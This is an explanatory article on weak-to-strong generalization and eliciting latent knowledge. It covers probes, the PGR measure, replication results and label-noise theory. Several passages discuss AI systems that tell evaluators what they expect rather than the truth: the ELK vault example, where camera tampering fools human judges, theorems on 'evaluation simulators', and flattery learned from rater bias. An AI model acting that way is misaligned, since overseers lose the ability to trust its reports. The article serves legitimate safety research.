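# Why imperfect labels bring out a model's knowledge on some tasks and not on others

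## What does it mean to elicit knowledge with imperfect labels?

Eliciting knowledge with imperfect labels means training a capable AI model on a set of answers, some of them wrong, so that it is right more often than those answers are. The idea comes from AI safety research. Developers steer today's models largely by having people judge the outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When a model writes a program too long and complicated for anyone to check, some of the judgments will be wrong. A model trained on those judgments might still judge programs better than the people did, or it might repeat their mistakes. Experiments have found both results, and which one occurs depends a lot on the task.

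A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when developers give a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust it to predict what comes next. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to provide them. To predict text well, the network has to learn a lot about what the text describes, including how programs behave and what people find helpful. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, which gets the pretrained model to do a particular job. In the simplest kind, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give. The label for a piece of code might be "correct" or "incorrect".

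Ground truth is the set of correct labels for a task, whether or not anyone has them. A good test suite gets close to ground truth for a short program, but nobody may have it for a million lines of code. The labels then come from whatever imperfect source is available, such as a hurried contractor, a smaller model, or an automatic checker with a bug. A source like this is called a weak supervisor, and the labels it produces are called weak labels.

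A pretrained model can easily know more than such a supervisor because it was trained on more text than any person could read. Researchers in this area use "know" loosely to mean that the model's internal state contains the information, even if its answers do not reflect it.

### Eliciting and teaching

In the standard illustration, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) argue that a model that can generate complicated code should intuitively also know whether the code does what the user asked for. Suppose a junior programmer labels a thousand programs as correct or incorrect and gets two hundred of them wrong. Training a model with no notion of correctness on these labels is teaching, because the model has to build that notion from the examples, errors included. The training is elicitation if the model already represents correctness, along with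 other properties of a program such as its length and style. The labels then only need to indicate which property the programmer means, and eight hundred right labels out of a thousand may be plenty for that.

Researchers can check, at least roughly, whether a model contains the notion. They usually train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes its input). If the probe predicts well, the activations carry the information in an easily readable form. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded a small open model's activations on 444 programming tasks, after the model had read each task but before it had written anything. A probe on those activations predicted with an AUC of 0.88 whether the code would pass its tests.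 (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing.) Predicting from the length of the task description alone gave 0.66. The result is suggestive, but the probe's input never includes a program, so the probe may be detecting how hard the task is for the model more than whether any particular code is correct.

A more direct test has the model read finished programs. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) compared activations on correct and incorrect programs for the same task, then used the direction along which they differ to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, this worked 50 to 56% of the time across four models. Asking the models how confident they were in each program worked at most 41% of the time. Choosing the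 program to which the model assigned the highest probability worked only 5 to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because language models had written the incorrect programs and the correct reference solutions read less like model output. A model's latent knowledge is information of this kind, which it represents internally but does not reliably state.

The activations in the code example do contain information about correctness, but there may be no single clean "correctness" feature for labels to identify. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) reran the extraction in 576 configurations, changing the prompt, the place where they read the activations and the method for computing the direction, among other things. No single configuration came out best. They also fitted the direction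 on pairs of programs that differed only in the bug. On BigCodeBench, this direction separated those pairs with high accuracy but did not carry over to ranking ordinary candidate programs.

The line between eliciting knowledge and teaching it is not sharp. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a mathematical model of an intermediate case. Pretraining has given the strong model a low-dimensional subspace that contains the wanted concept, but not the concept's exact direction within it. Training on a weak model's outputs then finds that direction, and the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the subspace rather than that of the whole input. In this case the strong model does learn something new, but pretraining has already narrowed the search to a small subspace.

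### Two models that fit the same labels

Labels may fail to bring out knowledge that a model has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and gave its best-known example. An AI operates a high-tech vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the security camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering, and the problem is to get it to report what it represents.

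An obvious approach is to add a question-answering part to the system, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, and to train it on easy cases where people are sure what happened. The question might be whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator looks up what the AI's own model of the situation contains and puts it into human terms. It reports the truth as far as the AI has it.
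- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. It predicts the judge.

On the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give identical answers and perfectly labeled training data doesn't favor either. Their answers differ when a thief has fooled the camera, with the direct translator answering no and the human simulator answering yes. Imperfect labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces the judge's mistakes and therefore fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

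Translation is also hard because the AI may represent the world differently from a person. A person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault or in a robber's bag, while the AI might store what occupies each point in space. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement accompanying the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

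Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems, with code review as one of their examples. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable value under the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, which gives the evaluator's best guess. One theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system, meaning one that scores as well as possible under any change of circumstances, is an evaluation simulator. Another shows that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among robustly capable systems may still produce the evaluation simulator.

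The theorems depend heavily on their conditions. If the labels contain learnable errors, a system that scores perfectly against them has to reproduce those errors. Real fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect score, and it is more likely to reach some of the solutions that fit the labels than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that neural networks fit simple functions first. If the truth is simpler for a pretrained model to express than the supervisor's quirks, training may arrive at the truth and leave many of the errors unlearned. But some errors are simple too. Raters who favour answers that agree with them create a rule that is very easy to learn, and the paper gives the resulting flattery as an example of an error that persists. The theorems establish that labels and scores alone cannot guarantee honesty, but only experiments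 can show what a given model will do on a given task.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The experiment is awkward to run with people as the supervisors, since the interesting cases are the ones where nobody has ground truth to compare against. Burns and colleagues got round this by putting a small model in the place of the human. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. Then have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes and all.
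2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the larger model can bring to the task.

The researchers know the ground truth and use it to score all three models, but they never train the student on it. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested them on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer.

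A student that merely copied its supervisor would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. Such imitation is the counterpart here of the human simulator, and Burns and colleagues would expect straightforward fine-tuning to produce it if training data were unlimited. In their experiments, with limited data and few passes over it, the students almost always did better than their supervisors. They call this weak-to-strong generalization.

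Pretraining seems to be what allows a student language model to outperform a weaker supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots that the developers of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, had saved during pretraining. Students from early snapshots failed to outperform their supervisors, while later ones succeeded, and the change looked more abrupt than gradual. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is theoretically possible without pretraining in some special settings, so they limit their claim to how it arises in language models. The result fits well with the idea that imperfect labels bring out knowledge a model already has, since an early snapshot has little knowledge to bring out.

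The small model is an imperfect substitute for a person, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. First, their students had no special practice at predicting small models' answers, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people's answers and so more likely to imitate a human judge. Second, the pretraining text contains plenty of human work on the tasks in the experiment, and knowledge that goes beyond anything people have written down could be harder to elicit.

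### Measuring the result

A student's accuracy means little without the other two numbers. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a gap of 20 points. A student at 80% has recovered 10 of those points, so its PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. With the same supervisor and ceiling, other students would score as follows.

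| Student accuracy | PGR | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | −0.2 | The student is worse than its supervisor |
| 70% | 0 | The student is no better than its supervisor |
| 80% | 0.5 | The student has recovered half the gap |
| 90% | 1 | Weak labels did as well as ground truth |

PGR can mislead in two ways. When the gap is small, tiny differences look large. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a student at 89% also scores 0.5, and a one-point measurement error would change that score to 0 or 1. PGR also doesn't show which mistakes the student has made. Out of 100 test questions, the student at 80% might have kept all 70 of the supervisor's right answers and fixed 10 of its 30 errors, or it might have fixed 25 errors and introduced 15 new ones.

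For that reason, Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor agreed. If the supervisor is right on 70 questions and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 85, then at least 15 of the shared answers are wrong. Under plain fine-tuning, they often found that the agreement rate was higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so even students that were more accurate than their supervisors were copying some of the errors.

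PGR is still the usual measure, and it varies widely between tasks. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on language classification, but usually only about a tenth on reward modelling. The choice of models cannot fully explain this variation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same small supervisor and larger student throughout, and a training method that had worked on chat preferences also worked for checking mathematics but failed for checking code.

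Three main explanations are possible, and more than one may apply to the same task. The first is noise. Random errors have no consistent direction, so a learner with enough examples can average them out. The second is the error pattern, meaning which examples the supervisor gets wrong, because a student can learn mistakes that follow a rule. The third is salience, which is how readily the pretrained model picks up the wanted concept from little or poor evidence.

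## On which tasks do strong models recover the truth, and on which do they not?

Most of the results that these explanations have to account for come from plain fine-tuning, the baseline that Burns and colleagues used in 2023. The student learns to predict the weak labels, with nothing added to help it resist the supervisor's errors. In their experiment, language classification and reward modelling gave contrasting results, and chess showed a third pattern, in which the outcome depended on the size of the gap between the student and the supervisor. Later work on open models has confirmed some of these results, but it also suggests that the tasks are less directly comparable than they seem.

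### The 2023 results by task

All the models were base models, which means that they had gone through pretraining and nothing else. The details of the three kinds of task matter for comparing them:

- **Language classification.** The 22 public datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The researchers turned each one into a series of two-way choices, balanced so that guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice science question, for example, becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is correct.
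- **Chess puzzles.** The model reads the list of moves that led to a position and writes the best next move. The supervisor labelled 50,000 puzzles with the moves it would have played itself.
- **Reward modelling.** The human comparisons of responses came from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's own reward models.

Researchers often give PGR as a percentage, so that 50% means half the gap. Under plain fine-tuning the results were as follows.

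| | Language classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical PGR | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors | Near zero with the smallest supervisors | About 10% |
| Best PGR | Often above 50%, for the largest students | Above 40%, when student and supervisor are close in size | Almost never above 20% |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | No clear improvement |

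In the chess column, PGR can fall even when the student stays just as good. With the smallest supervisors, larger students were hardly more accurate than smaller ones. Larger models did keep improving when trained on correct labels, which raised the ceiling, so the students recovered a shrinking share of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also tested the chess models zero-shot, giving each model the list of moves and letting it continue without fine-tuning. In some cases, a student with a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same model did zero-shot, so fine-tuning on weak labels had suppressed an ability that the model would otherwise have shown.

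PGR doesn't reflect this kind of damage because its formula leaves out the student's accuracy before training. For example, if the supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, the untrained student 45%, the trained student 35% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 25/70, or about 36%. That looks like moderate success, even though training lowered the student's accuracy by 10 points.

Wrong labels may not be the only cause of the damage. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with correct labels, the models did about as well on hard puzzles as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse. Easy puzzles and weak players' moves might both teach a model to perform below its ability, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause is the same in both cases.

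### A student that had never seen a label

The pretraining data may already have included examples of the tasks given to the student language models. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely, for example, that the data contained simple science questions much like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets. Weak labels might then only be bringing out abilities the student had already learned from similar examples.

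To avoid this, they ran a smaller experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks trained on images with DINO, a method that uses no category labels. The task was ImageNet, in which a model sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The researchers froze each student network and trained a linear probe on its activations, using AlexNet's answers on 40,000 images as the labels. They tested each probe on another 10,000 images.

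| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out categories that a network has formed without anyone naming them. As in chess, the better student (ViT-B/8, by 3.5 points) has the lower PGR, because its ceiling is much higher.

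A linear probe on frozen activations can fit far fewer functions than a fully fine-tuned network, which might have made AlexNet's mistakes harder to copy. Burns and colleagues got qualitatively similar results from probing and full fine-tuning on their language tasks, which makes this somewhat less of a concern.

The image result depends on the data, though. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) had the supervisor label images unlike those it had learned from. One test used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs degraded by blur, noise and other corruptions. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions. The task was still image classification, so the task alone does not determine whether a strong model recovers the truth.

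### What held up on open models

The finding that has held up best is also the most basic one, that students outperform their supervisors on language classification. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. It took over the datasets from the original experiment and added a few more, for 25 in all. On four of them the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. On the other 21 the student beat its supervisor every time, though by amounts that varied a lot from one dataset to the next. (EleutherAI's standard recipe included a small bonus for confident predictions, so this was not quite plain fine-tuning, but the group found only weak evidence that the bonus made a difference.)

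In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters supervised a Qwen model with 7 billion on a text classification task. The Qwen model recovered 42% to 51% of the gap, depending on whether training included an extra loss term.

The most informative replication compares only three datasets. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) mainly test their own method, but they also report plain fine-tuning as a baseline. The student is always Qwen-14B. The three datasets are SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (questions about a short text that require common sense).

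| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 18% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |

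With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the labels for the three datasets were about equally accurate and the ceilings were close together, but the student gained 13.2 points on SciQ and 1.0 on BoolQ. The results have no error bars, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are too wide for it to be an artifact of how PGR is calculated. PGR ranges from 4% to 46% within language classification, which is about as much as it varies between Burns and colleagues' three kinds of task. Their language figures are medians across datasets, which hide such variation.

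None of the six plain results reaches 50%. This is consistent with the original finding, where PGR rose with the size of the student and the figures above 50% came from the largest models. But "about half the gap" is a poor estimate of how much a mid-sized model will recover on a particular language task.

Reward modelling is harder to judge because whether weak labels help or hurt can depend on the model family. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. Under plain fine-tuning, the Llama student beat its supervisor on all six datasets, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, while the Qwen student did so on only three. On HelpSteer3, a helpfulness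 dataset, the Llama student gained 1.7 points and the Qwen student lost 3.1.

The pretraining experiment by Yao and colleagues also used preference data. After the early pretraining snapshots (roughly the first 15 of 154 for Pythia), both students, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, outperformed supervisors with about a billion parameters.

These results are consistent with the original finding that reward-model students usually beat their supervisors by a little. They neither confirm nor refute the 10% figure, because it came from supervisors that often used thousands of times less computing power than their students, and the open experiments have no comparable difference. The gaps in the open experiments are also so small that a percentage of the gap means very little.

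### When the gap is too small to measure

Le and colleagues tested two pairs of models on six datasets. The twelve gaps between supervisor and ceiling were all small, ranging from 0.08 to 5.3 points.

The gap between supervisor and ceiling was narrowest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, where the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. The student scored 88.79%. Its gain of 0.82 points over the supervisor was about ten times the gap, which gives a PGR of about 1,000%. Repeating the training with different random seeds moved these accuracies by around half a point, so the gap could easily have come out negative.

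Negative PGRs are also hard to interpret, because similar values can reflect different gaps in accuracy. The Qwen student's PGR was −88% on HelpSteer3 and −89% on UltraFeedback, another helpfulness dataset, but its accuracy was 3.06 points below its supervisor's on HelpSteer3 and 0.41 points below on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues warn about such extreme values and report the difference in accuracy next to the PGR.

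The ceiling, which is the score of the same model trained on ground truth, is not a true maximum either. In 5 of the 12 combinations, the student trained on weak labels scored higher. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the ceiling fell below the supervisor's score on two of the four tasks, one testing commonsense sentence completion and the other everyday ethics, and the paper leaves the performance gap recovered (PGR) blank for them. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), which has students write out solutions to problems, reports PGR for several supervisors and concludes that the differences between them are not meaningful.

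The low reward-modelling figure in the original experiment looks much more like a real effect than like noise from the same problem. The gaps were certainly narrower than for the other tasks. The accuracies that Burns and colleagues plot for reward modelling lie between roughly 60% and 72%, whereas their chess plot covers the whole range from 0 to 100%. But unstable measurements scatter in both directions, and PGR stayed near 10% and almost never passed 20% across many pairs of models.

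A different complaint about PGR is that it compares the student with the wrong alternative. Somebody who has a few true labels could use them to train a weak supervisor, or could skip that step and train the strong model on them directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a measure for this choice, called OPR:

OPR = (error of the strong model trained directly on the few true labels) / (error of the student trained on weak labels)

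Error here means excess error, beyond what the best possible model would make. If OPR is below 1, using a weak supervisor was a waste of effort, however high the PGR. OPR is the right test for a developer who is short of labels. It fits the safety problem less well, because the small model's true labels are only a way to produce a supervisor of limited ability, and a human judging superhuman work has no such labels to provide.

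### Are the tasks comparable?

Even if the low PGR on reward modelling is real, it might be weak evidence about preferences as such, because Burns and colleagues' three kinds of task also differ in several other ways.

One difference between the tasks was the training schedule. Students made two passes over the language data with early stopping, five over the chess data without it, and one over the preference data. More passes give a student more chances to learn the supervisor's errors, which may have hurt its results on chess. Burns and colleagues partly tested the effect of the schedule for reward modelling by checking how much PGR would have risen if training had stopped at the best moment, judged by ground truth. The gain was typically only about 5 percentage points, so the schedule doesn't explain the difference between reward modelling and language classification. They report no such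 check for chess.

**Noisy ground truth.** What counts as ground truth in reward modelling is the opinion of a rater, and raters disagree and make mistakes. It is tempting to blame the low PGR on this, but a little algebra shows that random mistakes in the test labels can't be responsible. Suppose a fraction e of the test labels is wrong at random, and a model's true accuracy is a. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

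a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The same conversion applies to the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. In the PGR formula, subtracting one accuracy from another removes the added e, and the factor (1 − 2e) cancels from the numerator and denominator. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12, which makes the measurement noisier but does not change the expected PGR.

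Systematic quirks in the ratings can make PGR misleading. If raters tend to prefer long answers, the ceiling model learns that preference from their labels and scores well for it. A student that judged helpfulness better but had not learned the preference would score worse, and its PGR would drop. Le and colleagues' data give some reason to take this seriously. A Llama model scored 61% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on HelpSteer3's ground truth, and 73% when trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels, although both sets of labels are supposed to record which response is more helpful. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the style of the responses, so not all of the 12-point gap comes from the raters. In UltraFeedback, the "ground truth" preferences come from GPT-4's ratings rather than from humans.

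Neither Burns and colleagues nor Le and colleagues scored their students against cleaner preferences, such as pairs on which many raters agree. This leaves untested how much of the low PGR on reward modelling comes from quirks in the ground truth.

The chess student has to write a move, while the language and preference students choose between two options. When there are only two options, a wrong label is always the other option. In chess it can be any of dozens of legal moves, so a supervisor's errors may be scattered or may follow a style of play. An obvious way to test whether this difference matters is to make chess a two-way task, by showing the student a position and a candidate move and asking whether the move is best. Burns and colleagues did not try this. *Trust Functions* (2026), which returns to chess puzzles with Qwen3 models as students, changes the input from a list of moves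 to a list of pieces and their squares, but its students still have to write the move.

Even without that test, the form of the answer can't be the main explanation. Reward modelling is a two-way choice and had the lowest PGR of the three. BoolQ is also a two-way choice, and Qwen-14B recovered 4% of the performance gap on it when trained on GPT-2's labels. ImageNet has a thousand possible answers, and the students recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

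The models had seen much more of some tasks than of others in pretraining, and what they had seen was not equally useful. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games, though only between players rated at least 1800, the level of a good club player. A model can learn a lot from such games about which moves people play without learning to find the best move, which is what solving a puzzle requires.

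*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) provides independent evidence that language models' chess ability depends heavily on how familiar the position is. Models played decently in positions that resembled those they had probably met in training. As positions moved away from normal play, move quality fell steeply and illegal moves became more common. If a student's knowledge of chess is this patchy, weak labels have less knowledge to bring out on unusual positions, although the same weakness would also lower the ceiling.

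Exposure might also explain the contrast between SciQ and BoolQ. Pretraining text states common scientific facts repeatedly, while the answer to a BoolQ question depends on its accompanying passage. Lang and colleagues did not test this, and their supervisors may instead have made more systematic errors on BoolQ.

Researchers have tested the role of exposure only in part. The DINO experiment shows that a student can beat its supervisor without seeing any labelled examples in pretraining, but it used images and only two students. Yao and colleagues varied the total amount of pretraining, which changes a model's knowledge of everything at once. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would pretrain two language models that differ only in whether their data includes text relevant to one task, and compare how much of the gap each recovers on that task.

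## When can a learner average out wrong labels?

A learner can average out wrong labels when the right label is still the most common one among examples that it treats alike. Suppose a reviewer randomly misjudges three programs in ten. Most programs with a given kind of bug still get the label "incorrect", so a learner that picks up the usual label for each kind of program can end up right about nearly all of them. How well this works depends mostly on which examples get the wrong labels.

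### Errors that fall at random

Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance r of being wrong. Take a task with two possible answers, positive and negative, and let p(x) be the chance that the true label of example x is positive. The learner sees a positive label on x either because the truth is positive and the label is right, or because the truth is negative and the label is wrong:

P(noisy label is positive) = (1 − r)p(x) + r(1 − p(x)) = (1 − 2r)p(x) + r

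The most accurate possible classifier answers "positive" whenever p(x) is above one half. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the noise does to that rule:

P(noisy label is positive) − 1/2 = (1 − 2r)(p(x) − 1/2)

If r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive and the two sides have the same sign. The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best classifier for the true labels. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls this property immunity. The learner doesn't need to know r, or even that some labels are wrong. At r = 0.5, the labels carry no information.

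A learner can average out more wrong labels when a task has more possible answers. If there are K answers and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right answer stays the most common label until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten answers. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits at increasing rates of label error. Its accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the rate neared 90%, then collapsed.

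### The price in data

Uniform noise leaves the best classifier unchanged but makes it harder to find. For example, the learner may be unable to tell the programs in a group apart. With an error rate of 45%, about 55% of them will be labeled "correct" if they are all correct, and about 45% if they are all incorrect. The learner has to detect that difference of 10 percentage points, whereas clean labels would give a difference of 100.

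In general the difference is 1 − 2r. The random fluctuation in a proportion shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many examples. The amount of data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2r)².

| Error rate r | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 2.8 times |
| 0.30 | 6.25 times |
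| 0.40 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 2,500 times |

The need for extra labels to offset wrong ones matters less for elicitation than for teaching. A pretrained model that could pick up a concept from two hundred clean labels might need about five thousand at r = 0.4, which is still a practical number to collect. A model that has to build the concept from a million clean examples would need 25 million.

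### Errors that favour one answer

Real reviewers often make one kind of mistake more than another, such as missing bugs more often than they raise false alarms. In class-dependent noise, the error rate depends on the true label but on nothing else about the example. Let a be the chance that a buggy program gets the label "fine", b the chance that a fine program gets the label "buggy", and p(x) the chance that program x is buggy. Then

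P(label is "buggy") = (1 − a)p(x) + b(1 − p(x)) = (1 − a − b)p(x) + b

Suppose a reviewer misses 60% of bugs and never raises a false alarm, so a = 0.6 and b = 0. Even a program that certainly has a bug gets the label "buggy" only 40% of the time, so a student that learns the most common label will call every program fine.

The labels still contain the information, because only buggy programs ever get the label "buggy". Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to recover it by changing the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Write ℓ(buggy) for the ordinary penalty on the student's prediction if the label were "buggy", and ℓ(fine) for the penalty if it were "fine". The corrected penalties are:

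- for a label "buggy": [(1 − b)ℓ(buggy) − aℓ(fine)] / (1 − a − b)
- for a label "fine": [(1 − a)ℓ(fine) − bℓ(buggy)] / (1 − a − b)

With this reviewer, a "buggy" label costs 2.5ℓ(buggy) − 1.5ℓ(fine), and a "fine" label costs ℓ(fine) as usual. A buggy program gets the first penalty 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The average is

0.4 × [2.5ℓ(buggy) − 1.5ℓ(fine)] + 0.6 × ℓ(fine) = ℓ(buggy)

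This is the penalty a correct label would have given. The correction works for any rates with a + b below 1, but the developer has to know them. Zhu and colleagues point out that estimating them from noisy labels alone requires further assumptions. Dividing by 1 − a − b also magnifies random fluctuations, so the correction needs more data as a + b approaches 1.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses that need no correction. They call a loss symmetric if the penalties for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the student predicts. Under uniform noise with error rate r, the expected penalty is then

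(1 − r)ℓ(true label) + [r/(K − 1)] × [C − ℓ(true label)] = [1 − rK/(K − 1)] × ℓ(true label) + rC/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every student, and the factor in front of ℓ(true label) is positive whenever r is below (K − 1)/K. So the student that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean loss, even if its model family doesn't include the ideal classifier.

If the student gives a label probability u, the mean absolute error is 2(1 − u). This loss is symmetric because the penalties for all K possible labels add up to 2(K − 1), whatever the student predicts. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is −log u. It has no upper limit, so a student that confidently contradicts a wrong label incurs a very large penalty, and training pushes it strongly towards that label. Mean absolute error avoids that pressure, but it also makes the student slow to learn from any label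 it finds improbable, including the correct ones it most needs to learn from.

### Errors that concentrate on hard cases

Weak supervisors tend to make more mistakes on hard examples than on easy ones. If 80% of the examples are easy and 20% are hard, a supervisor that mislabels 5% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones has an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%.

With unlimited data from this supervisor, a student can learn the most common label for every kind of example. It will then be right on all the easy cases, where the errors average out. On the hard cases the wrong label is more common, so it will get them all wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, two points below its supervisor's, and its PGR is (80 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about −0.11. If the same 18% of errors had been spread evenly across all the examples, the student could have reached 100%.

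Other error rates on the hard cases, with everything else the same, would give these results:

| Supervisor's error rate on hard cases | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 100% | 1 |
| 45% | 87% | 100% | 1 |
| 55% | 85% | 80% | −0.33 |
| 70% | 82% | 80% | −0.11 |
| 100% | 76% | 80% | 0.17 |

Between the second and third rows, the supervisor loses 2 points and the student loses 20. Real students have limited data and would decline more gradually, since at a 45% error rate the hard cases need about a hundred times as many examples. PGR rises again further down the table, but only because the supervisor gets worse while the student stays the same.

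Instance-dependent noise is the general case, where the error rate can depend on anything about the example. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives each example two error rates, one for each possible true label, and assumes that they add up to less than 1 for every example. The hard cases above break this condition, since two error rates of 70% add up to 1.4.

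A supervisor that missed 70% of subtle bugs but raised false alarms on only 5% of hard programs would satisfy this condition, because its two error rates sum to 0.75. Its labels would still indicate which hard programs were more likely to have bugs. But a student that learned only the most common label would label every hard program bug-free, so plain fine-tuning could fail to use the information in the labels.

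### Measuring how much signal is left

Zhu and colleagues measure the damage to each example separately, using what they call relative signal strength. For two answers it is

M(x) = (q(x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2), or 0 if this is negative

where p(x) is the chance that the true label is positive and q(x) the chance that the noisy label is. Under uniform noise M(x) works out as 1 − 2r for every example, the same quantity that set the price in data. An error rate of 18% everywhere gives 0.64. With the 82% supervisor, the easy cases have a strength of 0.9 and the hard ones have a strength of zero.

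The researchers then prove limits on how well any learner can do. Let ε be the share of examples whose strength does not exceed some threshold κ, and let n be the number of training examples. A learner that ignores the noise and picks the classifier that best fits its labels has an expected error, beyond that of the best possible classifier, of at most about

ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

where V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. (The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) More data shrinks the second term but never touches ε. For the 82% supervisor ε is 0.2, which matches the 20% of cases that its student gets wrong.

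Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other method does much better. If a supervisor labels 70% of a group of programs "correct", the programs may be correct and the supervisor wrong 30% of the time, or the programs may be incorrect and the supervisor wrong 70% of the time. The data look identical either way, so a learner can't distinguish the two cases. With two possible answers, the error that more data can't remove is at least ε/2 in the worst case, because a learner that could identify the unreliable cases could guess on those and get half of them right.

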